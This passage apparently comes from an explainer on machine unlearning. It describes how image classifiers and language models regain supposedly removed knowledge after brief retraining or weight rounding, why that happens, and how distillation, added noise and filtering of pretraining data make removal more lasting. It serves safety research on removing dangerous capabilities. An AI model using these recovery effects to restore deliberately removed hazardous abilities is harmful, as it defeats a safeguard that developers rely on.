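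Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues used the full control in 2025 with image classifiers, which take little compute to train. After unlearning, the classifiers correctly labelled about 50% of the images they were meant to forget. After further training only on images they were meant to remember, their accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never seen the forgotten images stayed at 50% after the same training, so the recovered accuracy must have come from what the other classifiers had learned before unlearning.

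### What the recovery says about storage

Hinton and Sejnowski saw recovery of unpractised items as a sign that a network stores them on shared weights. The recovery in language models supports this conclusion less directly. For random damage to a linear unit, the benefit is *k*/*n*, which is tiny for a few hundred facts and billions of weights. A transformer is not a single linear unit, but repairing random damage in this way seems unlikely to bring back most of the other facts.

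Unlearning isn't random damage, however. It trains a model to respond differently to a whole set of questions, and the easiest way to do so may be one change that affects all of them. Suppose that every question has an input of 1 on one shared weight and an input of 1 on a second weight of its own. Unlearning lowers the shared weight by 3 and leaves the others alone, which produces an error of 3 on every question. If the unit then relearns *k* of the questions, the size of the error on each of the others becomes

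3 / (*k* + 1)

Relearning nine questions reduces the error on all the others from 3 to 0.3, whether there are a hundred others or a million. The knowledge that distinguishes one question from another never changed, and retraining only reversed most of the suppression shared by all the questions. This would happen even if each fact were stored separately.

Large recovery is therefore good evidence that facts survived, but poor evidence about how the model arranged them. If the unpractised facts don't recover, they may be gone, or they may be in weights that the practised facts don't use, as with the items in the linear unit whose inputs don't overlap.

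### Which methods leave less to recover?

Siddiqui and colleagues found that they could predict how well unlearning would last from how far the weights had moved from their original values, and from whether the network kept working well at every point on a straight line between the old weights and the new ones. If it does, further training can move the weights back along that line without performance dropping on the way. When methods moved the weights further and left no such easy route back, less of the unlearned knowledge could be recovered. This agrees with the finding that rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning that changed them only slightly.

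A model can behave as if it never had an ability and still relearn it quickly. Bruce Lee and colleagues showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), using harmless abilities such as understanding Korean or multiplying numbers. They took a model that had an ability and trained it to match the outputs of one that had never acquired it. The two then behaved alike, but with a little further training the first model regained the ability much faster than a model without it could learn it. This is a saving in Ebbinghaus's sense, with a model that never had the ability as the baseline.

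The researchers had more success when they trained a new network with random weights to imitate the outputs of the model after unlearning. The new network learned the behavior in those outputs but not the abilities they no longer showed. Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then training the copy to imitate the undamaged version. More noise made the removal more lasting but required more training to repair everything else. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model trained from the beginning without the unwanted material, and took 60 to 80% as much computation.

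The linear unit suggests why noise helps here but did little lasting harm to the words in Hinton and Sejnowski's network. That network had few weights and was retrained on 18 of its 20 words, so retraining could repair much of the damage. In a network with far more weights than retrained items, most of the random damage lies in directions in weight space that retraining does not change.

The most reliable way to avoid leaving traces of unwanted material in a model is to keep it out of the original training. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2025 by filtering a dangerous subject out of the training text for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on text about that subject, far more than models trained normally and then treated with existing unlearning methods. Filtering only works if developers know in advance what to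 leave out, and it can't remove anything from an existing model.
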